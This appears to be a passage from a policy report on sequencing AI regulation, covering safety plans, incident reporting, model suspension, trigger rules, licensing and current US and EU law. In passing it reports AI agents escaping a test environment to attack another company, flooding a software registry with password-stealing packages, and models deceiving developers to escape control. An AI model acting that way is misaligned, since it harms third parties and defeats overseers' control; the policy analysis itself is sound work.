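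The inequality compares two expected losses. Without early rules, society expects to lose p0H to incidents and p0q0B to bans. With them, it expects to lose p1H and p1q1B, and it bears R whatever happens. The left-hand side is the expected loss that early rules prevent, first from incidents and then from bans.

### Working through the inequality

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the chance of an incident is 0.3 with or without early rules, so the first part of the sum is zero. Without early rules, half the incidents lead to a blunt ban (q0 = 0.5), and each ban causes a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from bans is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 units.

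| Effect of the early rules | q1 | Expected cost of bans | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials respond more narrowly | 0.3 | 9 | 6 |
| Officials respond as they would have anyway | 0.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Opponents gain a veto | 0.6 | 18 | −3 |

Rules that help officials respond narrowly to a crisis are worth making if they cost less than 6 units. Rules that don't change the response are a waste, however little they cost. Rules that give opponents a veto, as the EU's approval law for GM crops did, do damage in addition to what they cost.

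Early rules can also make a ban shorter or narrower without making it less likely. Italy's privacy law didn't stop the regulator from blocking ChatGPT, but it let the regulator give OpenAI a list of conditions for lifting the block within twelve days. If q1 stays at 0.5 and an orderly process halves the cost of a ban to 50, the expected cost of bans falls from 15 to 7.5. In this example, that saves more than lowering q1 to 0.3 would.

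Preventing incidents may matter even more. Suppose early rules cut the chance of an incident from 0.3 to 0.25, and an incident does 200 units of harm. The rules would then prevent 0.05 × 200 = 10 units of expected harm, plus another 2.5 from the bans that incidents would have provoked. People who support early rules mainly to avoid bans may be relying on the weaker of their two reasons.

The inequality counts only bans that follow an incident, but no accident caused the halts on GM crops or commercial drones. If early rules make such a halt possible, R should include its expected cost. B is the cost of a ban minus the harm the ban prevents, so B is negative for someone who thinks the next models could kill everybody. For that person, making bans less likely counts against early rules.

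Nobody can measure these quantities for AI, so the inequality won't tell a legislator what to do. It does help to sort the possible rules, because they change different quantities. A reporting duty has a small R. A fair procedure for suspending a model lowers B. Licensing could lower p by more than either, but it has the largest R and might raise q. That suggests this order:

1. Rules that produce knowledge: published safety plans, incident reports and independent investigation.
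2. A legal way to suspend a single model, together with trigger rules for defined capabilities.
3. Licensing, once an agency exists that can enforce it.

### Rules that produce knowledge

Officials who can't tell where a danger is have to treat everything as dangerous, as Gatwick's managers did in 2018. Rules that give officials more information help them locate the danger. Opponents can't use these rules to stop a technology, because companies don't need anyone's permission under them.

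In a safety plan, a company writes down which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. After an accident, officials can check whether the company broke its plan or followed a bad one. A company that broke its plan should be penalized, but if the plan itself was bad, competitors may have the same weakness.

Incident reports matter most when the public can't see the incident. OpenAI told European regulators about its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the company did not report an episode in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. Regulators would have been less surprised by the July attack if they had known about the May episode.

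A company's own incident report is rarely enough, because the company chooses what to include. The United States investigates air crashes through the National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't write aviation rules or inspect airlines, so its investigators are free to blame the FAA. AI has no such body, so when Anthropic called the bypass minor and officials called it serious during the June dispute, nobody independent could examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. The Institute for Law & AI wants to let California's emergency services office compel records and testimony, examine a developer's systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

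Some evidence suggests that companies seldom find these problems themselves. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 publicly reported AI failures since 2020. Companies' own monitoring caught only 24 of them, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits exposed the rest. Among cases where the EU's duty to report serious incidents would be relevant, 83 per cent showed no sign of a report. The study relied on an automated keyword search of news reports, most of the failures predate the EU duty, and problems that companies fix quietly never enter the database. It is therefore weak evidence of who broke the law, but reasonable evidence that a duty to report incidents needs to come with a duty to monitor for them.

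The same study found some recall, suspension or withdrawal in 57.5 per cent of cases, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Taking one faulty system off the market is therefore quite common, even where no statute provides for it.

A trusted source of advice on AI needs to exist before a crisis. The EU created its food safety agency after the food scandals, when many Europeans had stopped believing officials about food. The nearest American equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no statute. A House committee voted in June to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But the center belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had signed the order against Anthropic thirteen days before the vote. The center would be more credible if it had to publish a summary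 of its findings whenever the government restricts a model. The public would then not have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the testers thought of Fable.

Labelling also belongs with these rules, because it removes the complaint that companies gave people something without telling them. That complaint greatly helped campaigners when unlabelled modified soya reached Europe. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and to mark AI-generated images, audio and video so that software can detect them. But labels don't necessarily reassure people, as Europe's experience with GM food showed. They also don't help someone whose computer network a model has broken into, so labelling can do more to build trust in everyday products than to reduce the dangers that worry Amodei or Sanders.

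### A legal way to suspend one model

The export order of June took two models offline worldwide because the government had no power designed for stopping one. A statute could provide a narrower power, on these conditions:

- The order names one model, or one function of it, and the danger it is meant to stop.
- Officials give the company written reasons and the evidence, and keep back only what they must keep secret.
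- The company can appeal within days to a judge who can see the secret part.
- The order says what the company has to do to end it.
- The order expires after a short period, perhaps 14 days, unless a judge extends it.

Amodei wants something similar. He would limit the power to his four dangers and add "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

On 12 June, officials using such a power could have suspended Fable 5, or only its answers to hacking questions. They would have had no reason to include Mythos 5. Anthropic would have known from the start that it had to build a better filter. Fable might still have gone offline for about two weeks while engineers built it.

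The suspension procedure also has to replace the older powers. If Congress leaves the export letters available for the same purpose, an official in a hurry can still use one. The statute should let the government restrict the release of an American model for safety reasons only through the new procedure, except perhaps in wartime.

### Trigger rules for defined capabilities

Legislators can write a trigger rule calmly, and it imposes little burden until the event or capability it names appears. The idea comes from the AI companies. In 2024, Anthropic described its policy as having an "if-then" structure, which requires stronger safeguards only when models become capable enough to need them. OpenAI's pause in August followed a similar commitment.

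A law might, for example, restrict a model to vetted organisations if independent testers find that it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The restriction would end when testers given a fixed number of days could no longer get past the model's safeguards. This would meet Ball's demand that lawmakers act on demonstrated ability. It would also avoid the argument about whether such a model will ever exist, because people who doubt it can agree to a rule they expect never to apply.

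The trigger should be a test of what a model can do. A fixed measure of training effort could miss small, efficient models with dangerous abilities, a criticism of SB 1047 that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. A test is more accurate, but someone must keep it up to date and stop developers from training models to pass it.

Europe and China are moving in the same direction, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to define tiers of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what current models can do, and developers estimate when their models will reach it. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that call for more safeguards and "red lines" that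 can stop development or release. Zhang and colleagues point out that such thresholds would fit into China's existing emergency planning for earthquakes and epidemics.

### Licensing, and who may block a release

Licensing would bar anyone from releasing a model without permission. It could prevent more accidents than the other rules, but it also lets officials stop a whole technology by doing nothing. European governments withheld approvals of genetically modified crops for more than five years. American health secretaries left an ethics board empty, which blocked federal money for IVF research. The FAA took nine years to replace its policy against unlicensed commercial drones with a workable rule.

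A licensing law should therefore take effect only once it can work, which is what Dickinson and Frazier mean by a sunrise clause. The agency would need enough staff to judge applications within a fixed time, tests that can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and independent evaluators whose results others can reproduce. Neither the United States nor the EU clearly has all of these yet. Funding is the easiest part. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency works to agreed deadlines.

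The law should also state who can block a release. If several governments or agencies each hold a veto, the most hostile one can block a release for everyone. Giving the decision to one named official is safer, provided the official must decide by a deadline and give reasons based on grounds listed in the statute. Legislators also have to decide what happens if the official misses the deadline. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model out, while automatic refusal would repeat what happened with the embryo board. A sensible middle course would be to allow a limited release to vetted users until the official decides, similar to Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview.

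A government can start licensing AI early instead of waiting for capacity, as China has. Since 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues, China has required companies to register certain public generative AI services and pass a security assessment before release. But a licensing system will check for whatever its government cares about most. China's assessment includes whether a model upholds "core socialist values", and Zhang and colleagues say the rules focus mostly on harmful content and security problems, and less on catastrophes.

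### How much of this is already law

California's SB 53 has required published safety plans and incident reports since January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as a choice of transparency over limits on what models can do. The law has already missed an important case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company in July. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that such incidents would often fall outside the law. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that somebody was hurt, though one of these also covers enormous financial damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a better definition of a reportable incident.

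New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration site on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* called the reporting deadline one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

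The text published by the New York State Senate defines a critical incident almost exactly as California does, so New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline applies to the same narrow set of events. The 72 hours begin only when the company learns enough to believe that an incident has happened, and OpenAI reportedly took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing. But New York also created a permanent office, paid for by the large developers, that can close some of these gaps by adding reporting duties through regulation, without a new law.

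New York gives no one the power to suspend a model. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, but the final law has no such rule. The closest provision bars large developers from operating in the state without a current registration. The penalty is $1,000 a day, so a company could ignore the requirement for a year by paying $365,000 plus the fees it owed.

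California's law requires disclosure, New York's adds an oversight office, and Illinois's adds annual independent audits. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, treats the three laws as layers of one system. He thinks the companies will probably follow the strictest version everywhere because running separate systems for separate places is awkward.

The European Union has more of the proposed sequence of rules in place than anyone else, including a way to remove a single model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Officials have to hear the company's side first unless the matter is too urgent, state their exact grounds, and tell the company how to appeal. The order doesn't expire by itself, which is the main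 difference from the procedure proposed above.

Europe's duty to report serious AI incidents is weaker than it appears. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished products, before they added rules for the underlying models. It covers deaths, failures of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and a cyberattack may cause none of these. The Commission's guidelines say that serious cybersecurity breaches count, and the Code of Practice gives companies five days to report them, but courts don't have to follow either document. The AI Act may also not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the July attack.

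The EU has postponed another large part of the Act, its duties for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. These were due to start in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. Legislators had set the date before anyone could know whether the rules would be enforceable by then, so they had to move it at the last minute.

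| Rule | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for the regulator | No |
| Incident reports | Yes, mostly after physical harm | Same limits, but the office can add duties | Yes, with an unclear definition | No |
| Independent investigation | No special power | No special power | The Commission can test models | No |
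| Suspending one model | No | No | Yes, without automatic expiry | Export letters only |
| Trigger rules | Each company writes its own | Each company writes its own | Each company writes its own | No |
| Licensing | No | Registration only | None for general-purpose models | No |

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July. It would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). After the Hugging Face attack, another supporter wanted to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). That was a narrow response to a frightening incident, and it was easy to propose because a bill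 already existed. But the House had not voted on the bill by mid-September. Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) found that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the floor.

A federal law could also remove rules that already work. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Dunne says states passed almost 150 AI laws in 2025, so a single national standard is a reasonable aim. But Congress should not override New York's law until it has created a federal office that can receive the same reports.

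### Could officials overuse an emergency power?

Officials may be tempted to use an emergency power. If a suspension is quick and legally safe, the chance of one after an incident (q) goes up, even though each suspension costs less. In the invented example, halving the cost of a ban does not lower the expected cost if every incident then leads to a ban, since 0.3 × 1 × 50 is again 15.

Anthropic's experience is a good reason to worry. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" under a 2018 law that Congress had passed with Russian and Chinese suppliers in mind. A federal judge in California concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but an appeals court in Washington has since upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The appeals court relied on the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate" and a broad dictionary definition of "manipulate". The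 Institute for Law & AI argues that on this reading almost any deliberate design choice could make a company a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Limits in a statute work only if judges are willing to enforce them, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

An expiry date does little to limit an order if the official who issued it can renew it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. Temporary bans on whole classes of things also tend to last. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2025.

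Powers over single products have a better record. The American health secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once if it is an "imminent hazard" to the public, but must then offer the maker a fast hearing. A secretary has used this power once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. This record overstates officials' restraint a little, since drug companies usually withdraw a dangerous product when the FDA asks. But it suggests that limiting a suspension to one model, and having a judge decide whether to extend it, would do more to prevent abuse than the expiry date alone.

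Officials issued the June order using powers designed for other purposes. This weakens the argument for giving them no blocking power at all, which is that they can't overuse a power they don't have. A new procedure would be an improvement only if it also stopped officials from using those other powers, and Congress might well refuse to include that limit.

### Could a trigger rule never fire?

A trigger rule may never fire because the danger never came, in which case the rule imposed almost no burden. It may also never fire because a company set the threshold itself. New York's law makes each large developer publish the thresholds it uses and fines those that break their own plan. But a developer can change its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company whose next model was about to cross a threshold could move the threshold first. Breaking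 the plan would also be cheap, since the highest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that a company's trigger can work, but OpenAI itself decided when the trigger applied and for how long. A legal trigger would need an outside tester and thresholds that only a regulator could change. Testers should also test the rule on existing models every year, because a rule that has never been triggered may contain undiscovered mistakes.

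The danger may also come from a hazard that nobody anticipated. Trigger rules can't cover such a hazard, so the suspension procedure has to deal with it.

### Could transparency be where lawmaking stops?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Companies have reason to agree, and legislators may lose interest in harder rules once they can say they have acted. None of SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the Illinois law includes a power to block a model. Starting with transparency and leaving harder rules for later would also be too slow if a catastrophe is coming soon, as some people fear.

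Legislators can reduce this risk by passing the suspension procedure and the reporting duties in the same statute, since the procedure doesn't depend on what the reports contain. Licensing is harder because nobody can yet promise that an agency will be ready. Legislators could at least require the agency to publish, by a fixed date, whether it can run a licensing system and what it still lacks.

The reports may also pile up unread. Dickinson and Frazier compare safety disclosures to the environmental impact statements that American agencies must prepare before large projects. An average statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and government auditors found little information on whether the statements are worth it. New York's new office is supposed to guard against this by publishing a yearly report, starting in January 2028, on incidents and any changes the law needs.
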